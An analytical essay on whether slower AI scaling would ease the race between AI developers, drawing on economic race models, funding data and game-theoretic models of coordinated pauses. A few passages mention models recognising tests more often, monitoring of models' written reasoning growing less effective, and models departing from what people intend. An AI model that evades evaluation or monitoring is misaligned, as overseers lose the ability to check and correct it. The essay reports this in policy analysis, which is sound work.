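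Followers are probably catching up partly because later-stage training is cheap. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same pretrained model for GLM-5.3 as for its predecessor and attributed every gain to post-training. Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs, which improve whenever the leaders do. The leaders may also have given up some of their advantage by choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese companies pressed ahead.

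### Do close rivals try harder?

The standard economic answer is yes. Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), modelled a multi-step race in which more effort makes a firm more likely to complete its next step soon. In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes.

In a small race of this kind, two firms compete for a prize of 1, and the loser gets nothing. A firm's effort is its chance of completing a step per unit of time, and the cost of that effort is half its square. Solving for each firm's best choice of effort gives these results.

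| Position | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader needs one step, follower two | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Both need one step | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Spending rises more than fourfold when the follower catches up with the leader. While the follower is behind, completing a step only lets it compete on equal terms, so it doesn't try very hard. The leader can relax a little because it wouldn't lose the race if its rival succeeded once.

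A follower may not compete at all. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied a race in which both firms would lose money if neither dropped out. If the firm that starts first can always stay ahead, even a tiny head start makes its rival quit at once, although the rival might have won by luck. The leader will reach the point where staying to the end is worthwhile before the rival does, and the rival knows it would then have to quit anyway.

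A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of taking the lead. It can have that chance when the race includes an intermediate discovery that either firm might make first, or when firms see each other's work only after a delay. Both conditions hold in AI. A race that depended only on the size of training runs would favour whoever had the most chips, but reasoning training gave smaller companies an intermediate discovery to aim for. A slowdown may keep followers in the race by pushing companies towards new methods, even if it doesn't bring them closer to the leader.

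Philippe Aghion and colleagues argue that evenly matched firms innovate to escape competition with each other. Suppose two such firms each earn $2 billion a year, and a firm that pulls ahead would earn $10 billion. Pulling ahead is worth an extra $8 billion a year. If fiercer price competition cuts the matched firms' profits to nothing, pulling ahead is worth $10 billion, so both try harder. But a firm that is behind and can only hope to catch up would then gain nothing by catching up. In a 2005 study of British companies, Aghion and colleagues found that innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased, which they attributed to these two effects.

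Andrews notes an exception in a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner, where firms don't always try hardest when they are close. A firm with a moderate lead has no urgent need to defend it or to discourage its rival, so it is unclear how hard that firm should work.

The record of AI releases is consistent with the theory. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average in the early era of scaling, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. But releases would speed up in any booming market, and they were most frequent when progress was fast, so they are weak evidence of how close rivals behave in a slowdown.

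### If everyone can match the leader

The main objection is that there is less to win when rivals catch up. If customers can get nearly the same model from several suppliers, prices fall and nobody earns much by being first, which should lead companies to spend less.

Slower progress can narrow the gap between rivals and shrink the prize at the same time. In the small race above, effort is proportional to the prize. Once the follower draws level, the leader tries harder unless the prize has shrunk by at least 43%, and the follower tries harder unless it has shrunk by at least 62%. These percentages depend on the assumed costs, but weighing the two effects against each other is useful for any real market.

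Prices are under pressure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's launch price as $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5. In one of AISI's longer cybersecurity tests, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The leaders' revenue has grown anyway. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, when, by their measure, open models were catching up faster than before. They report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. A company can evidently lose most of its lead on benchmarks and keep its customers. The argument that the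 prize for leading will shrink is still a forecast.

The objection should be stronger in a real slowdown. Customers currently pay extra for the newest model because it can do work the last one couldn't. If new models stopped bringing new abilities, a cheap copy would be good enough for more customers.

### What people did when they fell behind

Racing harder can also mean taking more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this in July 2026. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

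Players who made unsafe choices risked a setback after winning or tying the race. The risk rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. After these predictions failed, the researchers ran an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, which produced the result in the paper's title.

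The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe choice. If the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round, a player's odds of doing the same were 83–90% higher. Position in the race had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen safely, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by 27% in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is statistically significant by the usual standard, and it barely meets the threshold.

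The effect of position also depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the coefficients imply that being a step further ahead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19%, which a simple fear of falling behind would not explain.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that risk-taking spreads between competitors than that laggards take more risks. Even if laggards do take more risks, a slowdown that brought them closer to the leader would give them less reason to. The leader might take more risks as its lead shrank, or it might copy its rivals. Harris and Vickers predict that close competitors spend more, but this experiment gives little reason to think that they also take more risks.

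### The United States and China

In November 2024, days after the first reports about Orion, Kevin Xu argued on his blog Interconnected that a plateau would ease the rivalry between the United States and China, at least for a time. American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Xu thought these controls kept Chinese developers one to two years behind, largely because the chips give the greatest advantage in pretraining. If the gains from larger training runs diminished, that advantage would shrink at about the same rate. General-purpose AI that surpasses humans would look further off, and so would the danger of the wrong country building it first. Xu still considered an early end to scaling unlikely.

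By most of the estimates above, Chinese developers did come closer than one to two years. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap in model performance fell from an average of 10–15% over the previous year to 6% in June 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts it at around 3% by October. An average like this can hide large differences. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a government study of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

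The rivalry did not ease after the Orion reports. Trump promoted the Stargate project ten weeks later. According to NIST, the US standards agency, his later AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. In July 2026, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had intensified the pressure on American companies and left the US facing a major policy choice. According to 佘, American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted that autumn against Chinese companies' alleged training on the outputs of American models.

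This looks like intensification between close rivals, but it doesn't refute Xu. Xu expected the race to cool once people believed advanced AI was a long way off, and that belief had no time to spread. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and R1 followed a month later. American officials then faced a closer rival and a technology that was still improving quickly, so nobody can say which alarmed them more.

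Xu's argument about chips has held up only partly. He expected the most advanced chips to matter less as computing shifted from training to inference. Early reasoning training needed little enough computing power that DeepSeek could do it with restricted chips, as he might have predicted. But serving reasoning models to large numbers of users takes many chips. 佘 lists limited computing power and money among Chinese developers' handicaps. From late July to late October 2026, Chinese developers released only fast, cheap versions of their models and no flagships, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released major new models.

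Releasing open weights lets Chinese companies avoid part of this shortage. Anyone outside China can run a Chinese open model on American chips, and one American hosting company, Fireworks, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Export controls can therefore limit how many models Chinese companies train and how many users they serve themselves, but have much less effect on how widely other people use the models they release.

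A slowdown would also shrink the capability gap that a lead of a given length represents between the two countries. Epoch's index rose by about 1.2 points a month in the first half of 2026, so a three-month lead amounted to between 3 and 4 points. If progress fell to a quarter of that pace, a three-month lead would amount to less than 1 point, which is well within the index's margin of error. Neither government would have much reason to take risks for a lead that small, unless it thought a breakthrough was close.

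## Could investors end the race by withdrawing their money?

A developer that depends on outside funding may have to stop racing even if it still believes in its methods. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than its business brings in, and investors have to supply the difference. In the models of research races, firms can always pay for another year, so this problem doesn't arise.

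Investors can withdraw money mostly by refusing to provide more, because they can't easily take back what they have already put in. Someone who sells shares on the stock market sells them to another investor, and the company keeps the cash it raised. Lenders usually have to wait until a loan falls due. The effect of withholding money therefore depends on how long a company can operate without new funding.

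### From a disappointing model to a cancelled data centre

If a new model were little better than the last one, or worse than a rival's, customers would spend less than the developer expected. Investors would then lower their forecasts and pay less for the developer's shares, and lenders would charge it more interest.

A data centre project may not go ahead if investors expect it to earn less or if they want a higher return. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $2.5 billion a year, after running costs, for the five years before its chips become obsolete. If investors want a return of 6%, those earnings are worth $10.5 billion today and the project goes ahead. If they want 10%, the earnings are worth $9.5 billion and it doesn't. A 10% fall in expected earnings would also stop the project, even if investors still wanted only 6%.

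Cancelled projects hurt the companies that supply chips and buildings, some of which have borrowed heavily. The cancellations also leave the developer with less computing power for its next model, which may disappoint customers again. Eventually the developer runs out of money or sells itself to a competitor.

A lower share price alone would not stop an AI company from raising money. A company worth $1.4 trillion can raise $45 billion by issuing new shares that make up about 3% of the enlarged company. If its value fell by 80%, the new shares would have to make up about 14%. The existing owners would dislike that, but the company would survive. It would be in danger if investors refused to buy at any price because they doubted anyone would fund it the following year.

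### OpenAI's bad quarter

The first steps of this process were visible at OpenAI in December 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over 12 months) had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. That was about 20% below OpenAI's expectations, partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received.

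OpenAI had hoped to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It expected to use 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast in January. In September, it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company cut that target to $20 billion and was struggling to raise even that because investors disliked its opaque accounts and fast spending.

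The news affected suppliers too. On 4 December CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, although Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a Senate hearing the day before.

A scaling slowdown did not cause any of this. OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than it had in years, and Altman called GPT-6.2 very smart but admitted that the company had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. Investors kept funding the company in 2025, when its pretraining was stalled. They seem to respond to revenue, which follows technical progress only loosely.

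They also didn't abandon the field, but moved money from one competitor to another. On 17 November Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70–78 each, or $64 billion at most. The sale later that week raised $81 billion, and by 4 December the shares were trading 45% above the offer price. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share offering.

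### How long the money would last

The next table compares the two companies. Its third-quarter figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and Landymore. The figures for OpenAI's purchase commitments come from *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
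|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Money available | $130 billion (December) | $146.6 billion (September), before the share offering |
| Long-term purchase commitments | about $665 billion, to 2030 | $895.4 billion, over about two decades |

Some reports put OpenAI's quarterly loss at $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that this figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all the revenue from cloud partners' sales on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

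If OpenAI's $130 billion is all cash, it would last more than three years at the $40 billion a year the company expects to use in 2027. But that forecast presumably assumes growing revenue. Spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2030, OpenAI's purchase commitments come to about $150 billion a year, three times its annualised revenue. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, the $130 billion would run out in about 16 months, even with no other costs. The payments probably start lower and rise, though, and suppliers might renegotiate to keep a large customer in business. OpenAI doesn't expect to break even until 2029 or 2030, so it needs both revenue growth and patient investors.

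Anthropic could do without new investors for much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that before the share offering the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. Its third-quarter loss came mainly from unusual costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as blaming the loss on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

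Shareholders would also find it hard to vote Anthropic out of the race, because its founders control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

Anthropic is more exposed to its customers. It must pay for most of its future computing power whether it uses it or not. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that $441 billion (70%) of the company's $630 billion in contracts was non-cancellable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services by June. Many customers can leave with little or no notice.

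### Could a developer stop training and keep its business?

Investors who wanted profits could press a developer to stop training new models and earn money from its existing ones. The savings look large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. In the first quarter, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research, almost four times its gross profit. A developer that made these cuts would leave the race without going bankrupt.

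But a company that stopped improving while its rivals continued might not keep its business for long, because customers move fast. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending on models through APIs (the connections that let other software use a model), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 around its launch two months earlier. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as an admission that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

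Non-cancellable contracts also reduce the savings. If Anthropic has to pay for a cluster of chips anyway, stopping a training run saves the company little unless it can rent the cluster out, which would probably be hard after a crash.

### Who could keep paying

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses, but they no longer pay for AI entirely out of those profits. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that investment on the planned scale would force companies to rely more on debt. By June, even Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI, according to *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026).

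The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is just over 40% of the four companies' planned capital spending. The comparison is rough because the Bank's group may include Oracle and some of the money may repay older debt.

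If the bond market closed to them and they cut capital spending by the full $305 billion, they would still spend about $425 billion a year. That is slightly more than they spent in 2025, when the race was already under way.

That estimate may be too hopeful, since it leaves out borrowing that doesn't appear in the companies' accounts. Often a separate company borrows from private lenders, builds a data centre and leases it to a technology company, which may guarantee part of the debt. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) finds that a rising share of AI infrastructure relies on long-term debt and such arrangements. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the big companies' books.

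In a crash, the separate companies might be unable to replace loans that fall due. Private lenders tend to pull back just when borrowers need them most, and the technology companies would have to pay under their guarantees. All three are ways for trouble to spread, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services to central banks. Guarantee payments would come out of the cash that Google or Meta would need for training.

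The big companies would also lose customers. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the owner of xAI's Grok models. Some suppliers invest in AI developers that then spend the money on the suppliers' products. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

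If Anthropic failed, its four suppliers would keep the data centres it had rented, and all four build their own AI models. Of the leading companies, Google looks most likely to survive, because it has large profits, its own chips and models that are close to the best. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could also afford to continue, though their boards might choose not to. OpenAI would be in the most danger, along with smaller laboratories that have less cash in reserve than Anthropic.

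### What a data centre is worth after a crash

Cancelling a planned data centre saves most of its cost, but closing a finished one saves only the electricity, staff and repairs, because nobody can recover the money spent on the building and chips. A crash could therefore make training much cheaper for whoever is left.

Suppose a data centre costs $40 billion, lasts five years and costs $2 billion a year to run. About $32 billion of the price is chips and other equipment, in line with Tully's figure of around 80%. Ignoring interest, the owner has to earn $8 billion a year to recover the price and another $2 billion to cover running costs. Suppose also that a training run takes up the whole site for three months.

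| Situation | Yearly cost to cover | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A new owner bought the site for $8 billion | $3.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| The site stands idle, and its owner accepts any rent that covers running costs | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |

At the lowest price, a developer with $2.5 billion could rent five such sites instead of one. Under the 2020 scaling law, that would cut its model's error by about 8%.

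The survivors might also be harder to discourage than before. In the two-firm example, if a crash halved the $100 billion prize but cut the annual cost from $5 billion to $1 billion, the cutoff belief would fall from 10% to 4%.

Cheap capacity would not last, because the chips would age. The next large increase in computation would also need new sites at full price, and investors who had just lost money on the old ones would be slow to pay for them.

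The telecoms crash that followed the dotcom bubble shows how this can work. Global Crossing borrowed heavily to build a worldwide fibre network and went bankrupt in January 2002. Its shareholders lost their investment, but a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million, and the network kept running. The fibre stayed useful for decades, whereas a buyer of AI chips would get only a few years of use from them.

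### Would a crash stop frontier AI for years?

The argument that withdrawing investment would end the race depends on how much new money the race needs. Fortune (2026) quotes the BIS as finding that the AI boom resembles earlier investment booms that "ended with an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions". A recession would reduce the advertising and cloud profits that the strongest companies rely on. Chipmakers would cancel factories, which would delay the next generation of models. If shareholders punished every company that mentioned AI, even Google might find it easier to sell its existing models than to develop new ones.

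But models could keep improving even if spending stayed flat. If better data and methods kept raising efficiency at the rate Patel and Han measured, a developer with a fixed budget could still cut its models' error by 10% about every three and a third years under the same scaling law. Progress after a crash would probably be slower, because research on data and methods also needs expensive computing power, but it would not stop.

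The researchers would still be there too, and bigger companies would probably hire many of them, as they did with Inflection's and Adept's. One company could end up with researchers from two or three former rivals and cheap data centres for them to use. Competition regulators might block a merger between leading companies, but they would find it harder to object if one of them would otherwise go bankrupt.

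A crash would most likely remove several independent developers and slow the growth of training runs for some years, while a few rich companies carried on. The race would end only if those companies lost their profits or their managers decided AI wasn't worth spending them on, and investors' refusal to fund OpenAI wouldn't cause either.

### Would governments rescue a developer?

Governments could protect banks, pension funds and other lenders from large losses without rescuing any AI developer, for example by lending to the banks. A rescue for national security reasons, however, would have to keep the developer's researchers and computers at work.

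The American government has sent mixed signals about whether it would rescue a failing AI company. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker Intel. That November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop borrowing for AI infrastructure, but soon withdrew the idea. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading American developer failed, others would take its place.

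That argument holds while there are several strong developers. If a crash left only one or two, and Chinese developers were still advancing, Washington would have much more reason to step in. The same crash would not necessarily hurt Chinese developers, because companies such as Alibaba can pay for AI with income from their other businesses.

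## Would a slowdown make it easier to agree on going slower?

Even if neither technical trouble nor a shortage of money ends the race, the competitors could agree to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A scaling slowdown ought to make an agreement easier, because a company gives up less by pausing when its next model would be only slightly better, but it could also make a pause seem less urgent.

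### When two rivals would both stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from that exchange and modelled two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

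A firm that is level with its rival prefers to stop, as long as its rival stops too, once

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial t} \le \lambda$$

Here π is the firm's yearly profit, t is the time it has spent on development, and λ is the risk of disaster per year. The left side is the percentage gain in profit from further development if the rival made no further progress.

For example, suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year, and another year of development would raise that by 8% but carry a 4% risk of disaster. Continuing gives the firm a 96% chance of earning $10.8 billion a year, or $10.37 billion on average, so it continues. If the gain falls to 3% and the risk stays at 4%, continuing is worth 96% of $10.3 billion, or $9.89 billion, and the firm would rather stop.

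A firm can stop first because its rival, on seeing it stop, faces the same 3% gain and 4% risk and stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms that immediately see each other's decisions never go past this point, and that they stop earlier when the gain in profit is smaller. Applying this to a scaling slowdown is an inference from their model.

This inference may not hold, because part of the profit gain comes from taking the rival's customers, and a slowdown may not reduce that part. Suppose the 8% consists of 4% from selling a more useful product and 4% from winning the rival's customers. If a slowdown cuts the first part to 1% but customers still switch to whichever AI model is slightly better, the gain is 5%. That exceeds the risk, so it no longer follows from the model that the firms will stop.

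If a year of development adds less capability, it probably adds less danger too. If both figures shrank in proportion, to 3% and 1.5%, the firms would carry on as before. A slowdown makes stopping more attractive only if profits flatten while the danger keeps growing, perhaps because new models are barely more useful to customers but much better at hacking.

### Slow news and distrust

AI companies can't immediately tell when a rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where each firm finds out after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still bears the risk that its rival creates.

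Suppose a year of a firm's own development raises its profit by 3%, a year of its rival's development lowers that profit by 2%, the risk of disaster is 4% a year, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. With an average delay of one year, the possible outcomes have these values to a firm.

| Outcome | Value, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 9.9 |
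| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 9.5 |
| Neither ever stops | 7.7 |

A firm does much better by stopping first than by racing forever, but it does better still by stopping second, so each firm has a reason to wait for the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms in this position eventually stop, but later than they would if they could observe each other clearly.

If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, stopping first is no longer profitable, and both may race until a disaster happens. In this example, the average delay would have to exceed ten years, far longer than a company could hide the end of its training runs. But this threshold is very sensitive to how development affects profits. If a firm's own development raised its profit by 3.9% and its rival's lowered it by only 0.1%, a delay of about six months would be enough.

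Distrust is harder to deal with than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

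When trust is moderate, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can even make firms less likely to stop. Each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news is faster still.

A scaling slowdown does not directly build trust. It might weaken trust, because others might not know whether a company that went quiet had stopped or was working on a new method.

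### Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible

A slowdown could also make governments doubt that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is within reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how such doubt affects two states that each choose between racing and pausing. The model assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. It varies the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take.

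A pause is rational under a wider range of conditions when neither state can be confident that a sprint would win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both states pause, each has an even chance of an eventual safe win, worth 0.5. If one state races while the other pauses, it runs a 15% chance of catastrophe and wins 80% of the time when it avoids one. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe, so the state pauses only if it puts that harm above 1.2. If racing wins only 65% of the time when it avoids catastrophe, the state pauses if it puts the harm above 0.35.

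Doubt about feasibility is not enough on its own, because a pause also requires that states take the cost of losing control seriously. Roussel and colleagues think the range of conditions that favours a pause is currently limited, but that it is growing because people are more worried about AI. They cite recent advances in capability and more frequent incidents of unpredictable behaviour, both of which a slowdown would presumably make rarer. (Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.)

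The model also gives a reason to expect the opposite. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety is then most likely to decide the winner. If a slowdown brings China closer to the United States, the stronger temptation to race would offset some or all of the effect of greater doubt.

### Less danger and less alarm

Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh returned to the subject in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), with a model that gives less support to the idea that slowdowns help. Firms in the model can slow down, pause and start again, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety research has caught up.

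Two level firms that have just reached the limit of what is safe earn more by keeping to the speed of safety research than by racing forever only if

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here α is the percentage gain in profit from a firm's own progress at full speed, β is the percentage loss from its rival's, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant risk that would be as bad for the firms as the changing risk they would face in a race. With α at 8%, β at 2% and safety research at half speed, the firms gain from pacing only if the effective hazard is at least 3% a year.

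When the hazard is low, the paper finds that racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are equilibria, so companies may race even though they would prefer to slow down together. When it is high, lasting restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. A slowdown that mainly made AI seem less dangerous would therefore push companies back towards racing, while one that mainly reduced profits would push them towards restraint.

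The most hopeful possibility in this model is that safety research keeps its pace while capabilities slow. It would then be faster relative to companies' full speed, which favours pacing. It might even outpace capabilities, in which case companies could develop at full speed without getting ahead of it. But Fudenberg and Koh find that companies may race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they can.

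Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. The paper finds that if a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, a longer delay before deployment lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Such delays can be long; GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. A slowdown would help because a company would gain less by hiding its work for a few months.

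### What the politics of 2025 and 2026 suggest

Political will to slow AI development seems to depend on alarm, which in turn depends on progress. In September 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving faster than it had for years, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for Amodei's call for a slower pace. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on the tools needed for a slowdown.

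Even that level of alarm led to little action by the American government. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Washington seems very unlikely to have asked for more if AI had been advancing slowly.

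The timing isn't conclusive, however. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's cool reception, and its polling found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Hassabis and Amodei spoke about a pause in January 2026, before OpenAI's pretraining recovered. But AI systems as a whole kept improving quickly through those months, so nobody has seen how a general slowdown would affect public concern.

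If a slowdown hits only some companies, a company whose method has stalled gains from a freeze while its rivals lose, so the rivals will suspect its motives. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) quotes hostile replies to the latest pacing proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader accused the companies of asking everyone to slow down so that their own models would look less bad, and another thought OpenAI wanted a freeze before its cash ran out. Online comments are poor evidence of what either company intends, but competitors could easily suspect the same things.

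### A cap on log-perplexity

Any agreement also needs a limit that companies can measure. Such a limit is harder to write in a slowdown, because companies are changing methods and nobody knows which method will produce the next advance.

The proposal that Pachocki published with OpenAI's pretraining figures in November 2026 is a good test of this. He suggested "common limits", based on log-perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One advance he had in mind was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as log-perplexity falls, and models to recognise tests more often.

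A limit on log-perplexity would account for improvements in data and methods, but the older idea, a limit on training computation, would not. Kaplan adds that developers can use log-perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which would help a company avoid crossing a limit by accident.

How much a company gives up by accepting such a cap depends heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach it in about five months at METR's estimate of the 2026 pace, but in 2.7 years at the pace of 2023–2025. During a slowdown, companies could sign and give up almost nothing right away, because they wouldn't expect to reach the limit soon. The promise would matter only once progress recovered, when they would give up the most by keeping it.

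Error per token is hard to compare across companies because their software splits text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software uses more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If it used 30% more tokens for the same file, an Anthropic model that predicted the file exactly as well as an OpenAI model scoring 0.76 would score 0.58, well past the limit. Measuring error per character would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

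Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its log-perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could still do almost any job. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist, such as unusual training data or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Sometimes it would be unclear whether a company was cheating or had found a better way to train.

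### What companies would do instead

Anthropic mainly objects to what a cap on pretraining would leave out. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan said that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. In that case a rule, rather than a technical obstacle, would have redirected their work, and the resulting models could be just as capable but less safe. Lorica notes that Anthropic also worries that developers would use the slowdown to find better ways of training.

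A strict cap at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made during its pretraining stall, when Epoch's index rose by about 29 points. Such a cap would probably restrict companies more today, because they have already made the large early gains from reasoning training.

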